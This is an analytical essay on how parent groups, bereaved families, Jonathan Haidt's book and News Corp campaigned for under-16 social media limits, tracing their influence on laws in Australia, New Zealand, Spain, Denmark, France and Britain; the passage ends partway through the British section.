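# Parent groups and public campaigns on children's smartphone and social media use: what they changed, and what could carry over to AI

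## The campaigns, their demands and how their influence can be judged

Since 2024, parents, bereaved families, writers and newspapers in many countries have campaigned to keep children off smartphones and social media. Some ask other parents to wait longer before buying a child's first smartphone. Others want schools to lock phones away, or governments to make platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat turn young users away or build safer products. Governments have moved quickly. In early 2024 no country had a national law barring everyone under 16 from having social media accounts. Australia's parliament passed one in November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. The UK government's *Childhood first* (2026) says platforms must use age checks to keep under-16s out from 26 May 2027.

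A minimum-age law forbids platforms to give accounts to people below a set age, usually 15 or 16. The press often calls it a "ban", though the penalties fall on companies, not children. In *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, Perrino (2026) counted more than 60 countries formally exploring such limits in October 2026. Only seven had put one into operation, and their laws differed in the ages and platforms covered. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed a full ban. People in nearly all these places worry about children and screens, so worry alone cannot explain why only some have a law. Campaigners say they made the difference. Judging that claim requires knowing who they are and what they asked for.

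### Who campaigns

The most local campaigners are parents who organise through their children's schools. In autumn 2023 Elisabet García Permanyer started a chat group for families at her children's school in Barcelona, hoping to find four others who shared her views. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Just say no. European parents band together for smartphone-free childhoods*, the group had over 10,000 members across Spain by June 2024, and pairs of activists were asking parents at each school not to give their children smartphones until they turned 16. Britain's Smartphone Free Childhood also began as a parents' chat group.

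Some campaigners are bereaved parents, such as Ellen Roome, whose son Jools Sweeney died in April 2022, aged 14. Quinn, in *Bereaved parents hail Starmer's social media ban for under-16s*, linked his death to an online "blackout" challenge, but police said that searches of his phone and of a TikTok account had found nothing to explain it. Roome has since campaigned for bereaved parents to have access to their children's data and for restrictions on social media. The House of Commons debated her petition, and the official record, Hansard's *Children's Social Media Accounts* (2025), opens with an MP's tribute to her.

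Commentators supply arguments and proposals. The best known is Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University. In Australia, the radio host Michael Wipfli reached a mass audience with his campaign "36 Months", which sought a minimum age of 16 for social media.

Newspapers and professional advocacy groups have paid staff and regular access to politicians. News Corp, Rupert Murdoch's company and Australia's biggest newspaper publisher, launched "Let Them Be Kids" in May 2024 to demand a minimum age of 16 for social media. In Britain the NSPCC, a child-protection charity, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, had worked on platform regulation for years. Some groups fit more than one category. The Molly Rose Foundation is a charity with a chief executive and a policy programme, and its chair is Ian Russell, whose daughter Molly took her own life at 14 after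 viewing suicide and self-harm content.

### A book as a programme

Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, which Penguin Press published in March 2024, sets out a story in two parts. From the 1980s, he argues, frightened parents in the United States and elsewhere stopped letting children play unsupervised. Then, around 2010, smartphones with front-facing cameras and apps such as Instagram filled the gap, and adolescents moved much of their social life onto them. Haidt holds that the two changes together caused the rise in anxiety, depression and self-harm among teenagers, above all girls, a causal claim that other researchers dispute. He proposes four new norms:

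1. No smartphones before high school, which in the United States means about age 14.
2. No social media before 16.
3. Phone-free schools, with devices in lockers or pouches for the whole school day.
4. Far more independence, free play and responsibility in the real world.

Few books by academics become campaign programmes, but *The Anxious Generation* could, partly because its norms are so short. They fit on a one-page handout from the book's website, and a parent can repeat them at a school gate. The journalist Manoush has reservations about Haidt's case but attributes its persuasiveness to its being "actionable" (*My interview with The Anxious Generation's Jonathan Haidt*). The economist Horpedahl notes in *What's a Parent to Do?* that most of the recommendations are addressed to everyone and to nobody in particular. This helps a movement because a mother, a head teacher and a state premier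 can each find a part to carry out without waiting for the others, though it would be a defect in a policy paper. Parents have since built a campaign on the list itself, the Four Norms Challenge, which aims to sign up 100,000 parents (*The Four Norms Roadmap for Collective Action*).

Haidt's diagnosis also gives parents a reason to join a group. He describes their situation as a collective action problem, in which each person would prefer a joint change but loses by changing alone. A mother may think 12 is too young for TikTok and still allow it, because her daughter would otherwise be the only one in her class without it. *Why Parental Consent Policies for Social Media Do Not Help Families* (Haidt, Shea and colleagues, 2026) calls this a trap and cites experiments in which economists measured it among college students. If this is right, telling parents to be stricter will do little, since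 many already agree but cannot act on it alone. A parent group or a law can give them a way to act together.

### Four demands

The campaigns make four demands, and a different body has the power to grant each of them.

Voluntary delay, which requires only parents to act, relies mainly on the parent pact, a public pledge by parents in the same school year to delay giving their children smartphones. Parents in Greystones, Ireland, signed written promises after all eight of the town's primary school principals issued a joint letter in May 2023. Smartphone Free Childhood's pact, which CBS News described in *How a British couple sparked a global movement for a smartphone-free childhood*, sets a minimum age of 14 for smartphones and 16 for social media.

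A head teacher or an education ministry has to decide to make a school phone-free. Spain's government barred smartphones from primary schools in January 2024 and let secondary pupils switch them on only when a teacher needed them for a lesson.

A minimum-age law needs a legislature to pass it and age assurance to enforce it. Age assurance is any method of checking or estimating a user's age, from identity documents to facial estimation. Such laws differ in how much they leave to parents. Florida and France had already passed limits that let older teenagers in with a parent's permission. Australia's law has no such exception, and platforms face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Haidt and his colleagues think parental consent defeats the purpose of a minimum age, because once some parents agree, the others come under pressure again.

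The last demand is for safer design or legal liability, to change what platforms do to the children who use them. One route is a duty of care, which legally requires a service to assess and reduce the risks its design creates for users. Another is for families to sue companies over features that the families call addictive. Campaigners typically target infinite scrolling, autoplay, streaks and contact from strangers.

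Three of these demands match the first three of Haidt's norms. The fourth, safer design, is not on his 2024 list, although by November 2026 he and his colleagues were asking for it alongside a strict minimum age. Haidt's remaining norm, free play, which he ties to the earlier half of his story, matches none of the four demands. Campaigners for free play have no company to blame and no obvious law to demand, which may be why the idea has spread less.

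Campaigners broadly agree about delay and schools but have fought over the other two demands. In January 2026 the British parents' charity Parentkind published its *Social Media Ban Joint Letter* (2026), in which 26 public figures and campaigners from 13 organisations asked party leaders to back an under-16 limit. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Joint statement from children's and online safety organisations, experts and bereaved families* (2026) opposed a ban the same month. Its signatories included the NSPCC, 5Rights and several parents whose children had died. They argued that a ban would create a false sense of safety, drive children and those who prey on them to other parts of the internet, and leave teenagers to meet high-risk platforms all at once at 16. They also warned that LGBTQ and neurodiverse children would lose friends and sources of help.

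The two sides disagree mainly about what governments can make companies do. In the Molly Rose Foundation's *Children's and online safety campaigners issue joint statement on social media ban*, Russell objects that bans "let social media platforms off the hook", since a company that has shut children out faces less pressure to build anything safe for them. Supporters of a minimum age reply that years of asking for safer products have produced little, and that a partial limit still helps. The lawyer Matthew Bergman told LBC, a British radio station, that if 40% fewer children used the platforms, 40% fewer would receive suicidal content or bullying. He assumes that the children who leave are as exposed to such harm as those who stay, and that they do not meet it elsewhere, which opponents of a ban doubt.

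The two camps have since moved closer. Manx Radio's *Social media firms need to prove platforms are safe* reports that in May 2026 Smartphone Free Childhood, which wanted a ban, joined the NSPCC and the Molly Rose Foundation in asking that platforms prove themselves safe before admitting children. In the NSPCC's *Government must stand up to big tech*, the charity's head said that a ban would be better than the status quo if ministers did nothing else. But campaigners still disagreed when the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced an under-16 ban in June 2026. Roome welcomed it, as did Esther Ghey, whose daughter Brianna was murdered by two teenagers in 2023, while Russell said that it left algorithmic harm "wide open". It makes little sense to judge the British campaigns as one, because those who demanded a ban won much of what they wanted and those who demanded safer platforms got less.

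### How a demand becomes a law

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event, such as a child's death, that puts a problem on the political agenda. It does this by turning a statistical problem into a story about a named child, which a parent can tell to a minister. It does not have to prove anything about causes.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a political motive coincide, so that a law can pass. On this view, a campaign may matter less for raising alarm than for having a simple proposal ready when the window opens. Having a proposal ready doesn't guarantee that it will be adopted, though. In 2024, Australia's government had an official recommendation for a duty of care but legislated for an age limit first.

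Framing means choosing how to describe a problem, who is to blame and what should be done. "Let Them Be Kids" frames the problem as a stolen childhood, and Starmer's government used nearly the same language when it promised to give children their childhoods back. The safer-design groups frame it as a defective product, and libertarian opponents frame it as a job for parents. Haidt answers the libertarians effectively with his collective action argument, in which he accepts that parents are giving in and explains why they are not to blame.

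Critics of the campaigns often speak of a moral panic, meaning public alarm about a threat to social values that is out of proportion to the evidence. *Understanding the Australian Moral Panic about Young People's Social Media Use* (Bruns, 2024) reports a conference talk by the media researchers Justine Humphry, Catherine Page Jeffery and Jonathon Hutchinson. They listed five marks of a panic: concern, hostility towards the supposed culprits, consensus that the threat is real, disproportion, and volatility, meaning that the alarm flares up and dies away. In Australian headlines they found war and health metaphors, and far more support or neutrality towards a ban than criticism of it. The three later published a paper, which Digital Watch summarises in *Researchers analyse framing of youth social media use in Australian policy discussions*.

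Terry Flew, a professor of digital communication at the University of Sydney, thinks the label explains little. He argues in *To age-gate or not to age-gate?* (Flew, 2026) that the concern has arisen in too many countries for the mass media to have stirred it up, and that the word implies that worried parents are deluded. His first point is a good one against the idea that News Corp invented the issue, but weaker against the idea that News Corp turned a general worry into a particular law in one country. Headlines cannot show whether the alarm was disproportionate, because that depends on how much harm social media does. Whether a campaign caused a law is a separate question, since an exaggerated campaign can still be very influential.

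### Three tests of influence

Because no one can observe what would have happened in 2024 without Haidt's book or Roome's petition, researchers can instead use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by checking whether each step it predicts happened, and in the right order. For these campaigns, that means answering three questions.

**Did the demand come before the politicians changed position?** Arkansas passed its Social Media Safety Act, which requires age checks and parental consent for minors, in 2023. Haidt's book came out later, so it cannot have prompted that law, but it may have influenced how Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders spoke about the issue. Horpedahl heard her recommend four goals in her 2024 state-of-the-state address and recognised Haidt's four norms almost word for word. The Barcelona chat group, the Greystones letter and Spain's school rules also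 came before the book, so Haidt joined a movement that already existed in Europe and gave it a common list.

Passing this test is not enough to show that a campaign caused a change. In the week that Australia's limit took effect, Britain's culture minister, Lisa Nandy, said there were no current plans to copy it. Six months later the government announced that it would. British campaigners had been asking for a limit since well before both statements, so their demand did come before the change. But they were also asking for it while ministers were saying no, so something else has to explain the timing.

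**Do decision-makers' own records or statements show an effect?** In the UK government's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), Starmer says that he heard "first hand from families crying out for change". That is some evidence, but ministers risk nothing by thanking bereaved parents, and crediting them looks better than crediting pressure from the opposition. The Hansard record is stronger evidence, but it shows only that Roome's petition put a subject before MPs for an afternoon, not that it led to a law.

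South Australia offers better evidence of influence. Reuters' *Australian social media ban started with call to act by politician's wife* (2024) reports that the state's premier, Peter Malinauskas, said his wife had read Haidt's book and told him "you've got to do something about it". Politicians like to tell such stories, but he dated the conversation to May 2024, and anyone can check that he commissioned a report on a possible state age limit from a former High Court judge that same month. This supports the claim that the book moved one premier, whose state holds 7% of Australia's people. Showing that it influenced the federal government's decision would need separate evidence.

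Many causes other than the campaigns might have produced Australia's age limit. Reuters notes that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had said in March 2024 that it would stop paying news publishers, and that an Australian election was due in early 2025. IPS Journal's *A poor answer to a complex problem* blames the age limit largely on old media companies with a commercial grudge against the platforms. *Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Restrictions and the Policy Cycle* (Flew, 2026) gives weight to party competition. Australia's opposition leader promised an age limit of 16 within 100 days of taking office, and in Britain the Conservatives and the House of Lords kept pressing a reluctant Starmer. Slower causes include a decade of growing distrust of large platforms and the failure of industry self-regulation.

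A rival explanation for a law, such as party competition, reduces the campaign's share of the credit only if it would have produced the law without any campaign. Parties compete over what they think voters want, and a campaign may be the reason they think it. If so, the parents' pressure worked through party competition. News Corp complicates the judgement because it was a campaigner with a commercial interest. Its motive does not show that its campaign failed to influence anyone, but it does bear on whether the influence came from parents or a publisher. Comparing countries helps, because a cause that is also present in places with no law cannot be enough to produce one.

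### Why campaigners' own accounts are weak evidence

Claiming success helps campaigners keep volunteers motivated, attract donors and get the next meeting with a minister. Campaigners also see their own letters and rallies but very little of what happens inside a cabinet. There is a selection effect too, because after a law passes reporters mostly interview the groups that asked for it, and they rarely ask parents who organised just as hard where no law followed what they achieved.

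For example, LBC's report of Starmer's announcement says that the move follows an "LBC-led drive" to make children safer online. The announcement may well have come after LBC's drive, but Ghey had been campaigning for three years, and Smartphone Free Childhood, the Conservatives and several peers could also truthfully say that the move followed their own efforts. None of these claims would show that the person or group making it had made the difference.

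Opponents' accounts need the same care. Critics who want to discredit a law have a motive to overstate how much a newspaper proprietor or bestselling author did to bring it about. Accounts are most useful when they go against the interests of the person giving them. Horpedahl, for example, thought Haidt's evidence was far too weak to justify restricting teenagers' phones, but still reported that Haidt's book was already shaping what governors said.

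## Australia's law, and the countries that followed or stalled

Australia is the best case for applying these tests, because its parliament acted first and most of the steps towards its law can be dated. Several of those steps had little to do with parents. Other governments then took up the idea under different conditions. New Zealand is the most useful comparison. It had a well-organised campaign and a prime minister who agreed with it, but it still had no law in early December 2026.

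### Eight months in 2024

Australian politicians were quarrelling with social media companies before the big media campaigns began. Reuters reports that the federal government opened a parliamentary inquiry into social media partly because Meta decided in March 2024 to stop paying news publishers. The inquiry's subjects included age limits and the effects of the lost payments. In April 2024, two knife attacks in Sydney led to a legal fight between X and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, over false and graphic posts about the attacks. Opposition politicians began calling for age restrictions around this time.

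Prompted by his wife and Haidt's book, the South Australian premier, Peter Malinauskas, commissioned a report in May from the former judge Robert French. French recommended a national age limit instead of a state one. He also recommended making platforms responsible for taking "reasonable steps" to keep minors out, so that neither children nor parents would have to prove anything to the state.

Two media campaigns were running by then. Michael Wipfli promoted 36 Months from his breakfast show on Nova, a radio network that Rupert Murdoch's son Lachlan owns. The name refers to the three years between 13, when most platforms admit users, and 16. News Corp launched "Let Them Be Kids" the same month. Mel Pilling, who edits two of the company's Queensland papers, described its origins in Mediaweek's *‘This is their legacy’*. She had taken figures on the rise in self-harm and eating disorders since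 about 2011 to a meeting of senior editors, who agreed at once to act. The campaign began a month later. The meeting was therefore in about April, soon after both Haidt's book and Meta's announcement, so it is unclear from the timing which influenced the editors more.

Pilling built the campaign around bereaved parents. Emma Mason's daughter Tilly died at 15 after sustained online bullying. Wayne Holdsworth's son Mac, also 15, died after a sextortion scam, in which criminals obtain intimate images and threaten to publish them. Both parents had been trying to get attention before News Corp approached them. In mid-2024 they and others told their stories in its newspapers, and the parliamentary inquiry heard similar accounts.

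In June Peter Dutton, the opposition leader, promised an age limit of 16. In August the inquiry's interim report recommended a duty of care and took no position on an age limit. Malinauskas published his state plan in September, which would have barred children under 14 and required a parent's permission for 14- and 15-year-olds. The next day the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said his government would pass a federal version by the end of the year.

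In October South Australia and New South Wales held a social media summit that supported an age limit of 16. On 7 November Albanese announced that the National Cabinet, in which he meets the state and territory leaders, had endorsed that limit. Parliament passed the bill just after 11pm on 28 November, its last sitting day of the year.

### Who or what moved the prime minister

The campaigns began before the government decided to act, though the sources disagree about when it decided. According to Flew, Albanese and the premiers committed to a national age limit in May 2024 and differed only over whether to set it at 14 or 16. If so, the government decided within weeks of when News Corp launched its campaign, before the parents' testimony could have had much effect. Reuters dates Albanese's commitment to September, after an official poll in August. The September date fits better with Dutton's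 pledge, which would have been an odd thing to offer voters in June if the government had already agreed to it.

The South Australian plan followed the French and Florida model of a lower age limit with parental consent. The federal bill gave parents no say and set the age at 16, which 36 Months, News Corp and Dutton all wanted. The federal government therefore chose the campaigners' version over a detailed state model it already had. It said it left out parental consent because parents should not have to do the policing, which is close to Haidt's account of why parents cannot hold out alone.

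There is less evidence about what happened in private, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the story. Pilling says that in September 2024 she and another editor discussed the limit over dinner at the Lodge, the prime minister's official residence in Canberra, with his fiancée and senior staff. Some weeks later, she recalls, Albanese rang her and said, "Congratulations, we're doing it." Her account is good evidence that News Corp had access to the prime minister's circle, but weaker evidence of influence, because by Reuters' dates Albanese had already publicly promised a federal law when he rang. At most, the call concerned the final version. With an election coming, he also had reason to let a newspaper editor feel that the victory was hers.

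The influence of French's report is easier to trace, since the national scope and the "reasonable steps" duty appear in both his recommendations and the Act. Malinauskas credits Haidt's book for his interest, so each step from the book to the text of the law has some documentation except the last, Albanese's decision to make a state's plan national policy.

There are four other possible explanations for that last link. Critics of the law emphasize the publisher's quarrel with Meta most. In *A ban, a billionaire and broken trust*, Pryse Jones, who works in youth mental health, argues that the government put News Corp's interests ahead of expert advice. Pryse Jones adds that young people were choosing social media over newspapers, so the company stood to gain if they left. That motive is plausible, but the quarrel also helped the parents directly, because it was part of the reason for the inquiry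 at which some of them spoke. It is hard to say how much the parents would have achieved without the quarrel.

The government faced an election in early 2025, which gave it a reason to finish a popular bill before Christmas. The election explains less well why the government chose this bill, since another popular one could have served the same purpose.

Opposition support mattered most in parliament, because Albanese's Labor party had no Senate majority and the Greens rejected the bill as rushed and unfair to young people. Most of the opposition voted for the bill, although some right-wing members broke ranks over concerns about government overreach. Dutton had also removed the usual risk that the other side would campaign against a restriction.

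The remaining alternative explanation is fear of a patchwork, in which each state would set its own age and platforms would face different rules in Adelaide and Sydney. Rodrigo Praino, a politics professor at Flinders University in South Australia, told Reuters that the federal government understood immediately that the problem was best dealt with nationally. The one-day gap between the two announcements is consistent with his explanation, but it is equally consistent with the prime minister not wanting a premier from his own party to take all the credit, or with the two Labor leaders having coordinated.

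In March 2022 an earlier parliamentary committee found considerable evidence that young people were being harmed online, but no age limit followed. By 2024 there was a simple proposal, a best-selling book arguing for it, a newspaper group in dispute with Meta and an opposition willing to vote for it. The opposition began calling for restrictions before News Corp launched its campaign, so some kind of age limit might have come without the campaigns. But the campaigns were probably much of the reason Australia set the limit at 16 with no parental exception, and did so within eight months.

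Any split of the credit between the parents and the publisher is more speculative. Pilling says that the parents' efforts "really took off" once News Corp backed them. That claim favors her employer, but she is probably right about reach. She also says that she could not have run the campaign without the parents, which is believable because News Corp was in a commercial dispute with Meta and needed people whose motives nobody would question.

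### The objections to haste

Flew describes the episode using the policy cycle, a standard model that divides policymaking into agenda-setting, formation, decision, implementation and evaluation. He credits Haidt with getting the issue onto the agenda and calls this policy entrepreneurship, in which someone outside government promotes a problem and its remedy together. He calls the advocacy that followed "bottom-up", which fits Mason and Holdsworth but is less accurate for a campaign that newspaper editors approved at a meeting.

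He attributes the speed to several pressures. Global companies have the money and the control of information channels to wear down a slow-moving national government. The platforms also want a publisher's freedom to choose what they carry without a publisher's liability for it, a position that the economist Marshall Van Alstyne calls the social media paradox. Voters had lost patience with self-regulation, and politicians felt obliged to respond to what parents were experiencing. Competition with the opposition also hurried the government. Only some of these pressures depend on campaigners, and a government might rush for the same reasons on any issue where it expected a company to out-lobby it.

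Many researchers thought the rush produced a bad law. On 9 October 2024, the day before the summit opened, the Australian Child Rights Taskforce released an open letter against a ban. More than 100 Australian academics signed it, along with 20 international experts and 20 civil society organisations. The parliamentary inquiry's final report, published three days before the government introduced the bill, did not recommend an age limit. On 21 November the Australian Human Rights Commission said it opposed a blanket ban. The public had 36 hours to comment on the draft according to Flew, or 24 according to Pryse Jones. More than 15,000 responses arrived, most of them opposed, though some were automated.

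The inquiry gave the parents a national audience, and its members heard them at length, but it did not endorse the measure many of them wanted. The parents reached the prime minister through newspapers, state premiers and the opposition instead.

Pryse Jones also objects that nobody listened to the young people the law affects. She writes that the only young people in News Corp's campaign were those whose grieving families spoke for them. She cites Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which gives children a right to express their views on matters that affect them. She recalls that social media kept her in touch with her family and friends when, at 13, she spent three months in a hospital 60 kilometres away from them. Mental health organisations had told the government that young people often look for help online first. She points out that years of inquiries into mental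 health had produced recommendations that were not carried out, with officials explaining that change takes time, while this law took a few months.

The last point is fair, and roughly what a theory of policy windows would predict. Acting on advice about mental health services costs money and has no obvious opponent, whereas an age limit cost the government little and gave its supporters Meta to campaign against. Her complaint about missing voices is a strong criticism of the process, but it doesn't settle whether the limit was a good idea, because young people and their parents may both be wrong about that.

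Parliament also left much of the detail for later. Ministers did not decide which services the law covered until July 2025, when they included YouTube after first promising to leave it out. Messaging apps, Roblox and Discord were not covered. In March 2026 new rules redefined social media by features such as infinite scrolling and visible counts of likes, partly because Reddit was challenging the law in the High Court, arguing that it was not a social media company. Flew reports the argument that haste is a major reason many under-16s still have accounts. Some of these problems would have come up anyway, since lawmakers working more slowly would still have had to decide what to do about YouTube.

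### New Zealand: a campaign, a majority and no law

New Zealand's campaign, B416, was more of an elite project than most parent groups. In mid-2024, wealthy mothers began meeting with other well-connected people to push for a legal limit, according to RNZ's *The powerful women behind a social media ban campaign* (2025). The NZ Herald described it as a parent-led lobby group. Its chair, Cecilia Robinson, had founded successful companies, and its backers included Anna Mowbray, a co-founder of the toy company Zuru. Another founder, Malindi MacLean, said the time and resources behind the campaign were worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that many organisations had worked for free.

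B416 launched on Mother's Day 2025. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, attended with two MPs from his centre-right National party, Erica Stanford and Catherine Wedd. David Seymour also came, although his libertarian ACT party opposes a ban. A few days earlier, Wedd had proposed an under-16 limit as a member's bill, which an individual MP puts forward without the government's backing. This order of events does not show who influenced whom. The group had been meeting for about a year, long enough to lobby National, but Wedd had a bill ready before most New Zealanders had heard of B416. In 2024 National had also stopped pupils of all ages from using phones during the school day, so it needed little persuading that phones were a problem.

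The campaign drew some of the same objections as Australia's. Metro's *Blackout* (2025) complained that wealthy, mostly white business figures were offering one remedy for a crisis that falls hardest on poorer and Māori children, and that Māori, Pasifika, gay and disabled young people were missing from the campaign's publicity. Youthline, a counselling service, opposed the ban. Some young people supported it. Olivia Lakeman, 18, handed over B416's petition of about 45,000 signatures in November 2025 and said she had started seeing eating disorder and self-harm content at 14.

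Stanford, the education minister, accepted the petition and promised legislation. She also said that social media companies "love bans", because children get round them and the companies can carry on as before (RNZ, 2025, *Stanford promises change after social media ban petition outside parliament*), so her bill went further than an age limit. Platforms such as Instagram and TikTok would have to take reasonable steps to check that users were over 16 and assess the risks to all users under 18 at least once a year. A new regulator could pursue fines of up to 10% of global revenue (Neville, 2026, *New Zealand’s proposed social media ban for under-16s, explained*). The bill left out messaging services and AI chatbots used mainly for information or productivity.

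Luxon introduced the bill on 24 August 2026 without the votes to pass it. His coalition partners, ACT and the populist New Zealand First, used a clause in their agreements that lets them disagree with the government, and said they would vote against the bill. The Straits Times' *New Zealand opposition backs social media ban for under-16s* (2026) reports that a day later the opposition Labour party offered its support and called for a first reading before the election. Labour's votes would have given Luxon a majority, but he said there was no time. Graham-McLay (2026), in *New Zealand's prime minister proposes banning children from using social media*, notes that bills usually take months to pass three rounds of voting, and parliament was to dissolve on 1 October.

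Labour pointed out that a first reading was still possible in the three remaining sitting weeks. In October it promised to get the bill through its first reading within 100 days of taking office, according to *Labour pledges under-16 social media ban to select committee in 100 days* (2026) on News Wire, a site that uses AI to write its news. Labour also wanted an Australian-style duty of care and a right for users to switch off the algorithm.

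The election on 7 November changed less than either party's promises suggested. In the final results, National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, as MacManus reports in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (2026). Labour and its allies won 58 and have no way to govern. Luxon therefore needs the seven MPs of the centrist Opportunity party to stay in power, as Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) also reports. He still needs both of the partners who blocked the bill.

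National and Labour together have 76 seats, so the new parliament, like the old one, has a clear majority for an age limit. Whether Luxon can use it depends on the coalition talks. Moir (2026), in *Christopher Luxon's path to power littered with obstacles*, reports that Seymour wants the next government to pass laws only with its own majority. If Luxon agrees, he won't be able to use Labour's votes. Moir also thinks that bypassing his partners to put out the bill as a government measure will cause Luxon trouble later. The World Socialist Web Site, which regards the bill as censorship, expects it to pass because both large parties want it (*Bipartisan push to ban teens from social media in New Zealand*, 2026). The outcome probably won't be known soon, since Oliver, in *Kingmaker or spoiler?* (2026), doubts that there will be a government before the new year.

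New Zealand's outcome differed from Australia's because of coalition politics, and the quality of the campaigning had little to do with it. B416 had money, celebrities, a sympathetic prime minister and the main opposition party on its side, much as the Australians did. Albanese could accept the opposition's votes without offending coalition partners, because he had none. To do the same, Luxon would have had to go against the parties that kept him in office.

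### Spain, Denmark, France and the European Union

Spain is the clearest European case of parents acting before the government. Elisabet García Permanyer's chat group in Barcelona grew into a national network, Adolescencia Libre de Móviles ("mobile-free adolescence"), and the government's school phone rules followed within months, in January 2024. That June, ministers approved a draft law to raise from 14 to 16 the age at which a child can consent to a platform's use of their data. In February 2026 the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said he would bar under-16s from social media.

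The order of events is consistent with parents having had influence, especially on schools. The evidence that they influenced Sánchez's announcement is weaker. They had asked mainly for voluntary delay, which needs no law, and he spoke two months after Australia's law took effect, so he could as easily have taken the idea from Australia as from the parents in Barcelona.

In Denmark, official bodies took the visible steps. A government-appointed commission on children's wellbeing recommended in February 2025 that children should not have smartphones before 13. In October the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, told parliament that phones and social media were stealing children's childhood, much the same framing as News Corp's, and proposed a minimum age of 15. A month later most parties agreed to it, with an exception that would let parents give permission from 13. Danish parents had also organised,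 so this is not a clear case of a government acting without them, but no Danish group had a role like that of B416 or 36 Months.

In July 2023, before Haidt's book and the Barcelona chat group, France's parliament voted to require a parent's permission for children under 15 to open social media accounts. The law never took effect because of doubts about whether it was compatible with EU law. In 2024, French families who blamed TikTok for their children's suicides or self-harm went to court. They added to the pressure for an age limit, but parliament had already voted for one. In June 2025, after a pupil killed a school assistant, President Emmanuel Macron said that France would ban social media for under-15s if the EU did not act. In July 2026, Flew still counted France among the countries considering a limit.

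France's failed law also shows why the EU matters. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, the European Commission supervises the largest platforms, and a member state that adds its own duties risks a legal conflict. National governments that wanted age limits therefore turned to Brussels. In September 2025 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she was watching Australia closely and would ask a panel of experts for advice. That November the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution in favour of a minimum age of 16. A year later the World Socialist Web Site mentioned EU plans to restrict access for under-15s. No Europe-wide parents' campaign on the scale of Spain's came before these steps. The pressure came mainly from governments, including those of France and Denmark, although each had to consider parents at home.

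### How far the comparison goes

A mass campaign by parents is neither enough to produce a law nor necessary for one. New Zealand had such a campaign but has no law, and France voted for an age limit in 2023 without such a campaign. Besides Australia, Flew lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, China and Brazil as countries that had adopted limits by July 2026. Vietnam and China are one-party states, whose leaders do not need to fear a petition or an opposition leader's promise. Governments can have their own reasons for controlling children's internet use, including a wish to control the internet in general.

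Campaigns can still make a difference. In Australia, campaigning probably helped to set the age limit, remove the parental exception and shorten the timetable. In Spain, it came before action on schools. In New Zealand, it helped to keep a proposal alive through a year in which National could not make it government policy. Campaigns may matter most in democracies where the main parties already lean the same way and no small party can block them, but two or three countries are too few to establish this as a rule, and the same cases could support a different one.

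The countries also copied one another, so they cannot count as separate evidence about what causes age restrictions. Comparative researchers call this Galton's problem. The copying was deliberate. 36 Months says its plan was to "set a global precedent" and create a blueprint for others, and its petition supports the parents' campaign in New Zealand. Pilling and Mason spent two days in a New York hotel working on the speech that Mason gave at the United Nations. B416 shared clips of Haidt and asked New Zealand to follow Australia. Flew writes in *The policy cycle propelled social media age restrictions* (The Policymaker, 2026) that Australia's law set off "a global race".

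This makes the influence of campaigns harder to measure. Several European governments acted without a campaign at home, but they may have been following Australia, where parents had campaigned, and in that case those parents deserve some credit for the European laws. Equally, a campaign that appears to succeed in a second country may have had less effect than it seems, if politicians there had already seen Albanese's government pass its law and win re-election in May 2025. Countries also change the law when they copy it. Canada's government introduced a bill in June 2026 that, by Flew's account, would keep teenagers off a platform until the company could show that it was safe, which is closer to what the safer-design groups want than to what News Corp asked for.

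The count of successes and failures is uncertain. Graham-McLay lists Canada among the countries that had enacted a ban by August 2026, but Flew reports only a bill. New Zealand counts as a failure for now, but its parties are still negotiating. If Luxon finds a way to pass a ban with Labour's votes in 2027, New Zealand will go from being the best evidence that a campaign is not enough to being an example of a campaign that took two years.

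## Britain: from a WhatsApp group to a government ban

British campaigners had the opposite problem to those in New Zealand. Keir Starmer's Labour government had the votes to pass an age limit but did not want one until January 2026. That June, it announced a ban for under-16s.

### A movement with no policy

Smartphone Free Childhood (SFC) began in February 2024 with an Instagram post by Daisy Greenwell, a mother who did not want to give her young daughter a smartphone. Parents who felt the same joined a WhatsApp group, and then local groups around the country. Volunteers called regional leaders represent the larger areas. Parents at individual schools do much of the daily work, such as arranging talks, running stalls at school fairs, asking head teachers to change phone rules and inviting other families to sign the pact.

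At first Smartphone Free Childhood (SFC) made no demands of the government. People kept asking for its "policy ask", SFC recalls in *This is what people power looks like*, published the day after Starmer's announcement, but it thought that culture mattered more than law and that politicians would have to listen if enough parents organised. Having just won, the group may remember its early days as more deliberate than they were, but the local groups did come before the lobbying. Having no policy probably helped with recruitment, since parents could join without any opinion about regulation, and SFC could later ask those members to write letters.

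### Letters to MPs

The first test came in autumn 2024 with the Safer Phones Bill, which the Labour MP Josh MacAlister had introduced as a backbencher. Smartphone Free Childhood's *Tell your MP to back the Safer Phones Bill* offered supporters a tool for emailing their MP in 30 seconds, a toolkit for meeting the MP in person, which it called the most powerful method, and a webinar on how to run such a meeting. SFC lobbies through a limited company that it keeps separate from its charitable fund.

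*Proposals to ban social media for children* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, records two government refusals in 2025. The minister Chris Bryant resisted a Liberal Democrat MP's attempt to raise from 13 to 16 the age at which children can consent to the use of their data. He said it was hard to know whether the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes platforms protect children from harmful content, went far enough until it was fully in force. The government was also not inclined to support a petition for an age limit of 16, signed by 132,000 people, saying in part that parents had a right to decide for their own children.

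In January 2026, SFC used a template email again, this time to ask for a minimum age of 16. Well over 100,000 people wrote to their MPs that month, and in *Raise the Age*, SFC later put the total at 250,000. After the government opened a consultation, SFC asked supporters to spend ten minutes answering it and to get their children to fill in the young people's version.

In the last weeks of the consultation, Starmer and his technology secretary, Liz Kendall, met the organisers of Smartphone Free Childhood (SFC) and some of its parents and their children at Downing Street. SFC's *SFC meets the Prime Minister* describes the group as "genuinely encouraged", though the group did not know what ministers would decide.

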